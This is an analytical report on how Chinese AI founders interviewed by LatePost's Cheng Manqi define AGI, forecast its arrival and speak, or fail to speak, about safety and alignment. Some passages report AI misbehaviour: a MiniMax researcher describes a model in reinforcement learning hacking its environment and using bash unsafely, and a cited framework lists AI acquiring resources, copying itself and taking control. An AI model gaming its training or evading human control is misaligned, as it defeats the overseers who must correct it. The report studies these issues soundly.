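# AGI ambition and safety in Cheng Manqi's interviews with Chinese large-model founders

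## Cheng Manqi, LatePost and the interviews surveyed

Cheng Manqi (程曼祺) is a Chinese journalist who covers technology for the business news outlet LatePost (晚点) and hosts its interview podcast, LateTalk (晚点聊). Her guests include founders of Chinese companies that train large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These founders compete with American labs whose leaders often talk publicly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability or more, and its possible dangers. Chinese founders speak at length mostly in Chinese and to business reporters, so interviews like Cheng's are a reasonable place to look for what they hope to build and whether it worries them.

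### The journalist and her outlet

The notes to a 2026 LateTalk episode, *Yang Linfeng of Onion Academy*, list Cheng as host and as LatePost's head of technology reporting. *从深度报道到长访谈* (2026), an essay on journalists who have taken up podcasting, describes LatePost as covering big technology companies, start-ups, investment and corporate reorganisations as well as AI. The portal NetEase (网易) republished the essay, signed "wiwi", from the technology site TMTPost. It compares Cheng with two other interviewers, Wei Shijie and Zhang Xiaojun. Wei's podcast is an independent writer's business and Zhang's is a studio for very long interviews, while Cheng's depends on a newsroom. According to wiwi, Cheng relies on LatePost's continuous tracking of the industry to choose guests, frame questions and fit the interviews to its reporting.

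LateTalk's audience is harder to identify, because the detailed figures cover all users of the podcast app Xiaoyuzhou. *对话的力量* (李, 2025), a Fudan University study of the app, found that 68% of users were women and more than 83% were between 18 and 35. Knowledge workers made up 45% and students 29%. Users listened for an average of 79 minutes a day. A technology show may well draw a different audience, and LateTalk's notes invite people interested in "technology, business, major companies, startups, and innovation" to join a listener group.

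The best clue to who reads Cheng's written interviews is where else they appear. Cheng's interview with Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, reached English readers as *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025) on Wallstreetcn, a financial news site that adds an investment warning at the bottom. This suggests that some readers are deciding what the founder's company is worth.

### A written interview and a podcast episode

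The written form is more heavily edited. The Lee interview begins with a reported introduction and a selection of Lee's strongest lines. About fifty questions and answers follow, under headings that mostly quote Lee, with notes explaining technical points such as how OpenAI's o1 model "thinks" before it answers. LatePost prints the questions under the outlet's name, so only the byline shows who asked them, and it is easy to credit the wrong interviewer. 网易's *对话 Liblib 陈冕* (2026) is a LatePost interview with Chen Mian, founder of the AI application company Evoken. It has the same layout and much the same tone, but Dong Hui wrote it and conducted the interview with a colleague.

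A podcast episode gives the guest more room than an edited article. The conversation with Yang Linfeng, who runs the education company Onion Academy, lasts 105 minutes, against an average of 59 minutes for an episode on Xiaoyuzhou. wiwi argues that an edited article also turns a messy conversation into a clear account and hides how the guest hesitated or changed an answer under pressure, while long audio keeps much of that. This is only partly true of the Yang episode, because LateTalk credits an editor on it, so listeners do not hear the raw conversation either. Yang's company also sponsored the episode.

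It is unclear whether guests approve a LatePost text before publication. The Lee interview keeps some moments that a cautious guest might have wanted to cut. When Cheng asks about ByteDance's part in the departure of Huang Wenhao, 01.AI's former head of pre-training, Lee laughs and says he does not know. When she asks whether Alibaba is paying fees beyond taking on his staff, he declines to give details. But a guest could approve a text and leave such moments in, so they are only weak evidence that guests don't have approval.

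### The companies

Seven companies recur in Chinese discussion of large models. Their positions have moved a long way since Cheng spoke to Lee in January 2025.

- MiniMax, led by Yan Junjie, saw its shares rise 109% on their Hong Kong debut on 9 January 2026, as Turing Post reported. Within months it had begun preparing a second listing on the mainland, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).
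- Zhipu, which Tang Jie founded and Zhang Peng runs, had just gone public when it co-hosted a summit called AGI-Next with Tsinghua University, the subject of ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). It is also seeking a mainland listing.
- Moonshot AI, led by Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi models. On some benchmarks its Kimi K3 came close to the best closed American models or beat them, according to 钛媒体's *对话叶奇意*, published in July 2026.
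- 01.AI, which Lee founded in 2023, has left the race for the largest models. By November 2025 it was building on other companies' open models, whose trained parameters anyone can run or modify, as Lee explained in 腾讯新闻's *彭博社专访李开复*.
- Baichuan, led by Wang Xiaochuan, has looked towards medicine: in a 2024 interview on 扬帆出海, a site for companies expanding abroad, Wang gave medical advice as an example of the clear use that large models need.
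- StepFun, led by Jiang Daxin, trains general-purpose models. Its standing in late 2026 is uncertain, as is Baichuan's.
- DeepSeek, led by Liang Wenfeng, grew out of the quantitative investment fund High-Flyer in 2023. Its breakthrough in early 2025 is still the event with which Chinese writers compare later ones, Kimi K3 included.

MiniMax and Zhipu went public within days of each other but make their money differently. *当AI必须展示其盈亏* (Sun, 2026), a Gartner analysis of their filings, describes MiniMax's route as application-driven and Zhipu's as infrastructure-first.

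A founder's view of the field can quickly become outdated, as Lee's own forecast shows. In March 2025 he predicted that large-model development in China would narrow to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, as his company 零一万物 recorded in *彭博社对话李开复* (2025). Sixteen months later Moonshot, a start-up, had a model near the frontier, and two other start-ups had raised money on the stock market. He may still prove right about the outcome, but the field has narrowed more slowly than he implied.

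### The interviews by Cheng

Only one interview with a large-model founder, the January 2025 conversation with Lee, is certain to have both Cheng's byline and a complete text. An earlier conversation with Lee is very probably hers too, because in January 2025 she reminds him of what he said "last time we talked", and he recalls discussing an unreleased model with her. The Yang Linfeng episode is certainly hers, but Yang's company makes lessons and does not train general-purpose models, so the episode is evidence only of how she works.

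| Guest and company | Date | Form | Occasion | State of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | May 2024 | Interview for LatePost; byline unconfirmed | Release of the Yi-Large model | Brief references in the January 2025 interview |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | January 2025 | Written interview, LatePost | Rumours that Alibaba was buying 01.AI | Full text, in machine English |
| Yang Linfeng, Onion Academy | 2026 | Podcast, LateTalk episode 167 | Sponsored episode on AI and learning | Detailed notes with a timeline |

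A January 2025 interview with Yan Junjie of MiniMax probably belongs with these interviews, but its byline and exact wording are unconfirmed. The bylines and exact wording of any interviews Cheng may have done with the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan or StepFun are also unconfirmed.

Several of the best-known founder interviews are not by Cheng. Yu Lili (于丽丽) wrote the 2023 profile of Liang Wenfeng's project for 暗涌Waves. English readers know the profile as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). The long conversation with Yang Zhilin in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* first appeared in the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn. These interviews are useful for comparison, but they are not evidence of what Cheng asks.

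The January 2025 interview followed rumours that 01.AI was short of money, had given up pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) and was about to be sold. Lee denied that he was seeking a buyer, but confirmed that 01.AI had set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud, that most of his training and infrastructure staff would become Alibaba employees, and that the company would stop pursuing the very largest models. Cheng presents this as the first time a Chinese large-model "unicorn" (a start-up worth over a billion dollars) had publicly announced a change of direction on that scale.

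### What Cheng asks about

Cheng puts 49 questions or prompts to Lee. They can only be sorted roughly, since several fit more than one category, but the proportions are fairly clear. About fourteen concern technology and which models to train. Ten are about the Alibaba arrangement, staff and management, and nine are about revenue and costs. Seven are personal, such as whether Lee regrets becoming a chief executive again. Five or six are about rivals and the prospects of start-ups in general. Only three concern AGI as an ambition, and none concerns the dangers of the technology.

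Cheng presses for specifics. When Lee says 01.AI gave up on ultra-large models "quite early", she asks when that was, then when exactly he made the decision. He answers that between May and June 2024 he cancelled Yi-X-Large, a planned successor to the model he had just released. She offers two explanations she has heard from others for Alibaba's motives, that it wanted to rescue its investment or that it wanted the engineers, and asks for his. Lee had said in May 2024 that he wanted to build the Microsoft of the AGI era, and she asks whether that dream is over.

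The timeline of the Yang Linfeng episode suggests similar interests at a slower pace. About 37 minutes cover his early career and his company's teaching method, and another 14 cover the years when money poured into online education. About 25 minutes are on AI, with little more than two on how well large models perform in teaching. The rest returns to the harshest criticism of his approach (that only a minority of children can teach themselves), whether a company must make money before it can pursue its goals, and what running a company is like.

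In both conversations Cheng brings outside criticism to the guest, and near the end she asks about the personal side of running a company. Some of this is house style. When Dong Hui interviews Chen Mian, he is also confronted with what others in the industry say about his pricing and asked about his state of mind. An interviewer with these habits will learn a lot about strategy, but she will hear about risk mainly when a guest raises it or when it has become a business problem.

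### AGI, alignment and anquan

There is no agreed test for AGI, so founders who say they are pursuing it can mean different things. Lee, for instance, ties it to training ultra-large models, while other founders define it differently.

Alignment is 对齐 in Chinese, a word for lining things up. Among safety researchers it means getting an AI system to do what people intend, especially when the system is too capable for people to easily check or stop. Founders often use it for something closer to product quality. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yan Junjie said better alignment, more efficient training and new network designs could cut his industry's error rates from 60–70% to single digits, according to TMTPost's *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years* (2024). Chen Mian, whose use of the word is further from the researchers', tells LatePost that alignment is the layer his company adds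 on top of other firms' models. He compares a model to a professional camera and his product to the photographer who understands what the client wants. Neither man is talking about how to control a system that might act against its makers.

The word anquan (安全) is harder to translate, because it covers both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for both food safety and national security. When 01.AI advertises anquan in deploying models for businesses, the word most naturally means protection of the client's systems and data. Dong Hui says, in introducing Chen Mian, that success does not bring an AI application company any closer to anquan, meaning commercial survival. A founder who promises to take AI anquan seriously could mean accidents, hacking, leaked data, forbidden content or a threat to the state. Only the surrounding sentences can show which, and a translator who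 picks "safety" or "security" makes that choice for the reader.

### Limits of the evidence

The English version of the Lee interview is a machine translation. It uses at least three names for 01.AI and three for LatePost. The translation is good enough to establish what Lee and Cheng discussed, and its figures and dates are usable, but it is a poor basis for any argument that depends on Lee's exact words.

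Lee is also an unusual guest because he was explaining why his company had left a race that others were still running. He tells Cheng he agreed to talk because the rumours had made him feel "the need to clarify". A founder in that position has good reason to describe the race as unaffordable, while founders still raising money to compete have reasons to say the opposite. More generally, founders choose whether and when to talk to LatePost, and they are likely to agree around a launch, a funding round or a crisis. Their answers reach investors, customers and engineers they would like to hire.

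It is hard to tell from these sources whether a subject was never discussed. Only a few remarks from the May 2024 conversation survive, in a later text, so a subject's absence from them is no evidence that it didn't come up. Podcast notes are somewhat better evidence, because a long discussion would probably have its own entry in the timeline, though a brief exchange would not. Even a complete written interview shows only what LatePost published. Cheng may have asked about a subject, and an editor may have cut the exchange or the guest may have asked for its removal.

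## How the founders define AGI and when they expect it

Kai-Fu Lee and Cheng Manqi use the term AGI six times in the questions and answers of their January 2025 interview, and neither defines it. Cheng does not ask when it will come, and Lee does not offer a date. In December 2024 he reportedly forecast that AGI would arrive in about seven years, but the wording and occasion are unconfirmed. With Cheng, he talks about AGI almost entirely as an expense. Other interviewers have obtained definitions and dates from Chinese founders, especially Yan Junjie of MiniMax.

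### What Lee tells Cheng

Cheng asks Lee about the staff moving to Alibaba and whether 01.AI has to give up pre-training. Lee says it will continue, but that pre-training is about to split into branches, and that cost led 01.AI to abandon one of them early, the training of ultra-large models "in pursuit of AGI". When Cheng asks whether 01.AI has therefore given up on AGI, he answers that the pursuit takes "ample and even unlimited ammunition reserves", and that his priority for now is to get ammunition.

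Lee doesn't quite say yes. He could mean that 01.AI will return to AGI once it has money, or he could be politely giving up the goal. Cheng doesn't press him on this. She asks when he gave up, and his answer dates the decision but doesn't define AGI. When she returns to his old ambition of building the Microsoft of the AGI era, he says the dream isn't dead but he won't think about it for now. He adds that Microsoft's first product was also an application.

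Wallstreetcn announced in the headline of its English translation that 01.AI would "no longer pursue AGI", but Lee says nothing that definite in the text. LatePost's original title, which appears at the foot of the translation, doesn't mention AGI and instead quotes Lee's remark that the "soul-searching questions" about making money had come too quickly.

Lee argues that AGI is unaffordable because of diminishing returns. The "scaling law" is the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, and Lee thinks it is slowing. He says going from one chip to ten gives the value of about 9.5 chips, but going from 100,000 to a million may give the value of only 300,000. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. He puts the cost of running 5,000 to 10,000 chips at $200–300 million a year, roughly fifteen to twenty times 01.AI's 2024 revenue of a little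 over 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

The weak point in Lee's argument is his assumption that AGI needs the largest models. Cheng comes close to challenging it when she asks about OpenAI's o1. If longer reasoning before each answer can replace some pre-training, a smaller company might still be able to reach AGI. Lee treats her question as one about speed. He answers that a model that works in many steps makes users wait at each step, which gives fast models an advantage. That is a fair business point, but it doesn't address whether a smaller company could reach AGI.

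Lee changed his position within weeks. In January he told Cheng that open-source models could not yet replace 01.AI's Yi-Lightning on cost and performance, and that he would be pragmatic if one ever did. By 20 March 01.AI had adopted DeepSeek's models. 零一万物 records Lee comparing DeepSeek to the Windows kernel and 01.AI's platform to the rest of the operating system.

Lee also told Cheng that building the largest and best models was "definitely not something a startup can undertake". The evidence so far is against him. 范 (2026) gives the September 2026 ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？*. Foreign models held the first six places, but the best Chinese models came from the startups Zhipu (seventh) and Moonshot (ninth), ahead of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Lee's worry about money looks more justified. MiniMax, whose M3 model ranked seventeenth, made an adjusted loss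 of $293 million in the first half of 2026.

### Yan's tests for AGI

Yan has given at least two tests for AGI, neither in an interview with Cheng. According to 范, he told the podcast host Luo Yonghao in December 2025 that AGI will have arrived when AI contributes 2% of GDP, and that this might happen in two to three years. That would be between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

Yan's 2% threshold is hard to check. It is unclear whether Yan meant 2% of China's output, which is about $400 billion a year, or 2% of the world's, which is more than $2 trillion. It is also unclear what counts as a contribution. If building data centres counts, a country could reach 2% by spending heavily on AI, even if its models were weak.

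Eleven months later, Yan gave a quite different definition on a podcast with Lawrence Burns, an investment manager at Scottish Mortgage, a British trust that took part in MiniMax's stock market listing. He said AGI means that AI can develop new theories and that new scientific breakthroughs depend mainly on AI. *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), an account of the podcast by the tech outlet 字母榜, gives no date for when AI will meet this definition. In it, Yan says only that Chinese and American models are both at an early stage on the way to AGI.

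AI could easily pass one test without passing the other. It could add 2% to GDP through coding and customer service without producing a new theory, or make discoveries for years before they affected GDP much.

MiniMax has a further definition, which it regards as its own. Xue (2026), a vice president of the company, told the Shanghai Forum that from day one MiniMax had defined AGI as "an agent capable of passing generalized Turing Tests". Alan Turing proposed asking whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation, and MiniMax's version adds images, video and sound. Xue also set out five levels of progress:

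- L1: casual chat and simple questions
- L2: reasoning
- L3: agents that plan a task and deliver the result
- L4: innovation
- L5: running a complex organisation, like a group chief executive

OpenAI drew up almost the same set of levels in 2024. Xue thought models were very close to L3 in coding, but did not say which level counts as AGI. A machine would need to reach at least L4 to pass Yan's scientific test, but might pass for a person at a much lower level.

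Olive Song, a senior researcher at MiniMax, is perhaps the most candid. In a February 2026 episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said, "We can only know the definition of AGI when we achieve it." This view means nobody can hold MiniMax to any one definition, and it would explain why the company has several.

Yan has been more certain about whether AGI will arrive than about when. He told Burns that when he founded MiniMax, he believed AGI was worth pursuing but did not know when it would arrive, and that the release of ChatGPT convinced him everything had to grow faster and larger than he had planned. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025 he said AGI was bound to be achieved, according to TMTPOST's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025). He gave the range of two to three years a few weeks before MiniMax sold shares to the public.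 That estimate would have encouraged investors, but there is no evidence that this is why he gave it.

### Routes to AGI

Yan starts from the word "general". His grandfather wanted to write a memoir but could not type, and found it hard to organise decades of memories alone. Yan thought AI should be able to help, but the AI of the time mostly recognised images and speech for businesses. MiniMax later developed text, image, video, music and speech models together. Yan tells Burns that he also had a more practical reason for this. He didn't know what form the eventual model would take, so the team built every kind and planned to merge them later. He admits that early progress might have been faster with only one. MiniMax now plans to combine its language and video models in a single system.

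Yan expects much of the remaining progress to come from post-training, the work developers do on a model after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task many times and learns from feedback. Each attempt uses computing power, as a customer's request does, so a model that needs less computing power to run also needs less to improve. He hopes MiniMax will one day have the largest post-training system of any company and reach the frontier of AI that way. He also wants agents that can set their own goals during long tasks and check the results.

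Yan and Lee disagree most sharply about how cheap models relate to AGI. Both are short of chips and want cheap models. Lee tells Cheng that a company makes them when it can't afford AGI, while Yan sees them as a way to reach it.

Other founders worry more about shortages. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot believes that training on several media can ease a shortage of data and that synthetic data, meaning data that models generate, can help with energy limits, according to *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*. Zhang Peng of Zhipu told Fang Sanwen, founder of the investors' site Xueqiu, that the bottleneck keeps changing. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he recalls that many people once expected better algorithms to lead straight to AGI, and later feared that the internet did not hold enough data. At its founding, DeepSeek said more about its goal than its method,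 announcing that it would build real human-level AI and investigate the mysteries of AGI, as 于 reported.

Views of scaling have also shifted since Lee's interview. Xue says the scaling law will keep working for the foreseeable future, and expects faster progress because models now help build their successors. Xue believes this loop passed a threshold in coding at the end of 2025, and that other office work should follow within one or two years. The last two years fit this view better than Lee's. But Lee's claim was that the improvement from bigger models would not repay its cost, not that it would stop, and MiniMax's losses are consistent with that.

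### AGI as a reason for business choices

The clearest case is MiniMax's decision to put model quality above the number of app users. In 2024 Chinese AI companies were spending heavily to attract users. The ten biggest chatbot apps had together run more than 6.25 million advertisements, at a cost of about 1.5 billion yuan, according to KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025). Yan called the belief behind this spending, "that more users equals faster model improvement", a "massive misconception". KrASIA took the remark from an early 2025 interview without naming the interviewer, so it cannot be treated as an answer to Cheng.

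Xue argues that traffic matters much less for large models than for the consumer internet, where users generate data, the data improve the recommendations, and better recommendations keep users and attract more. A more capable model can suddenly do tasks that no earlier model could do, and this creates customers who did not previously exist. On this view, a company that wants AGI should spend its money on the model, and the users will come afterwards.

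The argument is persuasive for people who chat with an app and leave, but weaker for users in general. Yan himself tells Burns that outside developers show MiniMax what its models can do and what they still lack, which is one way users improve a model. MiniMax also needed its consumer apps. Talkie, where people talk to AI characters, reportedly had 29.77 million monthly users in December 2024, and consumer products brought in 71.4% of the company's revenue that year.

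By the first half of 2026 their share had fallen to 36.6%, and the rest came from businesses and developers. This fits Yan's argument, but 范 has a simpler explanation, which is that winning users for consumer apps is expensive and those users can easily leave. Serving users directly was also one of MiniMax's founding principles. When 环球时报 (Global Times) asked Yan why the company had begun with the underlying models rather than applications, he listed that principle first, ahead of going international and letting technology lead.

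MiniMax has since returned to usage as a measure, but it now counts tokens rather than users. On a results call in March 2026, Yan told investors that the value of an AI platform is its "intelligence density" multiplied by its token throughput, according to Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax conference call* (2026). Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model processes, and customers generally pay by the token.

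Yan has also tied his own pay to AGI. MiniMax's shares reached HK$1,330 in March 2026 but fell as low as HK$297.40 on 9 July, when a large block of previously locked shares became free to trade. The next day he told staff he would take no salary until the company achieved AGI. He also promised employees 4% of the company's shares from his own holding and set aside another 1% for open-source developers. The shares kept falling for more than two weeks. Yan might go unpaid until 2028 by his GDP test, or for an unknown period by his scientific test, but a founder who can give away that much of a listed company loses little by giving up a salary.

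### Open source until AGI

Yan told Burns in November 2026 that MiniMax intends to keep open-sourcing its models until AGI is achieved. The company first published its models' weights (their trained parameters) in January 2025, three years after its founding. Yan said then that if he could start again, he would open-source from the first day.

He has good commercial reasons. By his account, developers downloaded the video model H3 about 25 million times in a month and made around 300 models from it in the first two weeks. One of them, by the American company fal.ai, produces five seconds of video in three seconds. Companies and governments can run an open model on their own machines and keep their data private, which makes them more likely to become customers. The gift of 1% of the company's shares is part of the same strategy. MiniMax announced it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face,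 together with $2 billion of new funding and an "open-source roadmap toward accessible AGI".

Yan's promise to stay open "until" AGI is ambiguous. He may only mean "all the way to AGI", to stress how long he will keep it up. Taken literally, the promise doesn't cover anything after AGI, and it would end at different times under his different tests, perhaps in 2027 if the GDP figure decides it. He also told Burns that AGI is too important to belong to any single company, country or organisation. If he believes that, openness will matter most once AGI exists, which fits poorly with the literal reading.

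### Comparison with Western leaders

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told the launch audience "welcome to the AGI era", as 范 reports. Chinese social media filled with the news that AGI had arrived. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 发布后，OpenAI 又自曝「外星思维」，AGI 真的来了？* (2026) reports that some people agreed and others found the claim hasty. 范 leans towards Brockman's view. Astra can operate any program with a graphical interface by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard, and 范 thinks this begins to meet the autonomy part of the definition. Yan's scientific test, which he gave Burns two months later, requires considerably more.

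Other Western leaders have been more careful than Brockman. The table sets their tests beside the Chinese ones.

| Speaker and occasion | What would count as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lee to Cheng, January 2025 | No definition; the goal of ultra-large models | No date |
| Yan to Luo Yonghao, December 2025 | AI contributes 2% of GDP | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Yan to Lawrence Burns, November 2026 | AI develops new theories, and science relies mainly on it | No date reported |
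| Xue at the Shanghai Forum, 2026 | An agent that passes Turing tests in several media | No date |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | No date |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI, September 2026 | No definition reported | Already here |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, January 2026 | "Powerful AI", more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields | Possibly within one or two years |
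| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2026 | A system with all the cognitive abilities people have | About even odds by 2030 |

Yan is as ambitious as the Americans or Hassabis. He describes AGI as an AI on which most scientific breakthroughs depend, which is roughly what Amodei calls powerful AI, and the dates Yan gave in December 2025 are close to Amodei's. Lee expects less of his own company, but he still thinks AGI itself is a big thing.

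MiniMax and OpenAI differ in their stated aims beyond AGI. Xue said MiniMax's mission "is not to become a super-intelligent machine or system", whereas Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim past AGI at superintelligence. Judging by the technical plans, I would not make much of this difference. In the same speech, Xue describes models that speed up the building of better models and may one day run whole organisations.

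Neither group is very precise. Yan's 2% is the only figure in the table that describes AGI itself, and it is too vague to measure. Hassabis and Amodei describe abilities that could in principle be tested one by one, but they don't say how many failures would be acceptable. Brockman's line at a product launch is mainly marketing, and a forecast from a founder who is about to take his company public is partly marketing too.

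Lee believes American and Chinese companies differ mainly in what they want AGI for. He told Bloomberg in November 2025 that American companies are betting on a "winner-takes-all" outcome, in which the first to reach AGI crushes the rest and collects trillions of dollars in profit. He said Chinese companies build on one another's open models and share the gains, as 腾讯新闻 reported. Lee had an interest in drawing this contrast, because his own company by then depended on other people's open models. American leaders also don't describe themselves this way. In its charter, OpenAI promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity, which is similar to MiniMax's slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone".

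The two sides differ more in how they propose to spread the benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, while MiniMax gives its weights away and competes on price. In the tests 范 cites, a task cost $0.51 with MiniMax's M3, $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra and $8.75 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Cheap, open models put AI within reach of more people, but they are also what a company with fewer chips and a lower-ranked model has to sell. It is therefore hard to tell how much Yan's language about sharing AGI reflects conviction and how much it reflects his market position. He told Burns that the last 5% of the gap with the best American models may be harder to close than the first 95%. If MiniMax closes that gap, whether it keeps publishing its weights will be better evidence of his convictions than anything he has said so far.

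## What is asked and answered about safety, alignment and regulation

Cheng Manqi asks nothing about safety, alignment or regulation in her January 2025 interview with Kai-Fu Lee. Any count of risk questions can only be based on that interview. Founders and researchers at Chinese labs have said more about risk elsewhere, and in July 2026 the founder of Zhipu included safety in a company plan.

### Risk in the Lee interview

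AI risk can mean at least six things here: model errors, misuse, content that the state forbids, job losses, a company running short of chips, and developers losing control of what they have built. Cheng asks Lee 49 questions, none of them about these risks. Lee brings up chips and jobs himself, but the other four never come up.

Cheng observes that OpenAI and Anthropic build their own "teacher" models, the very large models that labs use to train smaller ones. Lee replies that Chinese companies face chip limits and raise far less money than American ones. Cheng then asks whether he has chosen to "hug the big leg", a Chinese idiom for attaching oneself to someone powerful. Both treat the chip shortage as a problem of cost, and neither mentions the American export controls behind it or the security fears that led to those controls.

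The exchange about jobs is the clearest case where Cheng could have asked a follow-up but didn't. Near the end, she reminds Lee that he has called work a curse left over from the Industrial Revolution and that he hopes a "Super Agent" will free people from tedious labour. She asks what he would do with his time if it existed. In the translation on Wallstreetcn, Lee says he would go on doing the work he loves, "as long as that work hasn't been replaced by AI", and spend more time with the people he loves.

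Cheng's question assumes the Super Agent will benefit people by giving them free time. Lee's condition raises the case of people who need the wages, and he could have said a lot about them, because his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* deals at length with the jobs AI may destroy. But Cheng moves on to ask what he would like to say to other founders. This is the light part of the interview, though, and her last question is about his wish for the new year.

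Cheng often asks about commercial risk. She asks whether 01.AI is in financial trouble, why senior people left, and whether customised work for business clients will bring the delivery delays that hurt earlier AI companies. She also asks how likely Chinese large-model start-ups are to fail completely, and Lee says there is no chance of it. American interviewers, by contrast, often ask lab leaders how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe for humanity.

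Lee gives Cheng another chance to ask about safety when he talks about Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time. He believes Anthropic was keeping its latest version in-house because it was slow and expensive, and because competitors who bought access used it to train their own models. Cheng asks how a teacher model improves a smaller one, but not who can check a powerful model that nobody outside the company can use. Few business reporters would have asked that in early 2025, but it is one of the main questions for people who worry about losing control of AI.

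### Alignment as reliability

In July 2024, Yan Junjie listed alignment among the ways to reduce errors, using the word to mean something close to reliability. TMTPost reported that he put the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 30–40%, about half his figure for Chinese models, and hoped for single digits within six months to a year. It is unclear which tasks he was counting. He worried that errors were putting users off.

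A model that makes fewer errors is safer in some ways, for example when someone asks it about a medicine, but it can still be dangerous. If it follows instructions almost perfectly, it is also more useful to a fraudster, and its rare mistakes may do more harm because people have stopped checking its work.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has a related aim, though he doesn't call it alignment. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, he argues that a user's conversation history with a model should be the best way to fit it to that person, and that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) shouldn't exist in the long run. This would help a model give each user what they want, but it wouldn't help when a user wants something harmful.

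Olive Song, the MiniMax researcher, comes much closer to what safety researchers mean. She told Turing Post that during reinforcement learning the model "tries its best to hack a lot of things". It makes heavy use of bash, a tool for running commands on a computer, sometimes in ways that the company's expert developers consider unsafe. MiniMax does "a lot of alignment" to stop this. The model is finding ways to succeed that its makers did not intend, which could matter a great deal in a more capable system. The interviewer had only asked which behaviours surprised her. Like Cheng on such subjects, the interviewer moved on quickly, asking next about MiniMax's new role-playing product.

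### Misuse and job loss

The clearest discussion of misuse in the material connected with Cheng comes from Wang Zihan, a researcher who is not a founder. In a February 2025 episode of LateTalk, Wang described being harmed by someone's misuse of an open model. It is unclear whether Cheng asked about this or Wang volunteered it.

This subject is important for the founders because many of them give their models away. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back or see what most people do with them. A user with some skill can also remove the model's refusals. Cheng and Lee discuss open models only as competition. Lee says no company should keep pre-training its own models when the results no longer beat open ones. Wang's story raises the separate question of what a model's publisher owes to people who never chose to use it.

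The most direct warning about jobs came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. It was the company's first public appearance in nearly a year. Chen expected AI to help people in the near term, start replacing some work in five to ten years, and take over most human work in ten to twenty. At that point, he said, "tech companies must take on the role of defenders", according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*.

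This warning is far stronger than Lee's half-sentence to Cheng. It is also odd coming from DeepSeek, which gives away models that could replace some workers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not deliver the warning himself. Thorbecke (2025) noted in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that Liang's last public appearance had been a February meeting with President Xi Jinping.

### Rules and commitments

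China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state. The company must also protect personal data, guard against discrimination, and stop and report illegal content. Since September 2025, a separate regulation has required labels on AI-generated material.

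Any founder who offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has therefore had to deal with these rules. Complying takes time and staff, so the rules would be a natural subject for a business interview, but Cheng doesn't bring them up with Lee. The Interim Measures do much less about loss of control. They exempt research and development that doesn't reach the Chinese public, so a company could train a very capable model for its own use without being subject to them.

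Chinese officials have considered the possibility of losing control of AI. In September 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Its list of risks includes AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people. The framework is guidance and does not bind companies.

Some companies have made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, together with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories agreed to publish the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. These cover data security, transparency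 and testing for dangerous behaviour.

The Seoul promise is more demanding because it could require a company to stop. An interviewer could easily ask a signatory what would make it cancel a model. Lee tells Cheng that 01.AI cancelled Yi-X-Large, but the reason he gives is cost.

### Tang Jie's letter

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, has gone further than the other founders. In an internal letter he told employees that Zhipu would launch a "Touch High" plan and put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial results. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) credits the news to LatePost without naming a reporter. The plan has four technical priorities:

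- long-horizon tasks
- autonomous agent systems
- fully self-training
- extreme safety governance

Tang very probably uses "safety governance" to refer to the behaviour of the models themselves, although the word anquan is so broad that the phrase could mean almost anything. Tang also singled out mechanistic interpretability as a major direction for safety research. This field studies how a model reaches a decision internally, which has little to do with filtering forbidden content.

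He had approached the subject differently in January. ChinaTalk reported that he told the AGI-Next summit that machines should learn to explain their own behaviour, including why they produced something and what their goals are, and that AI might one day be conscious. But a model's account of itself may be wrong or misleading. Interpretability could let researchers check that account against what happens inside the model, so the letter points to a better method than the speech did.

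But the other three priorities all make supervision harder. People see less of what a model does when it works alone for a long time, and less of how it changes when it trains itself. Tang may want safety research for this reason. Outsiders could more easily judge how serious he is about safety if Zhipu disclosed how much computing power goes to each priority, or delayed a release over a safety problem.

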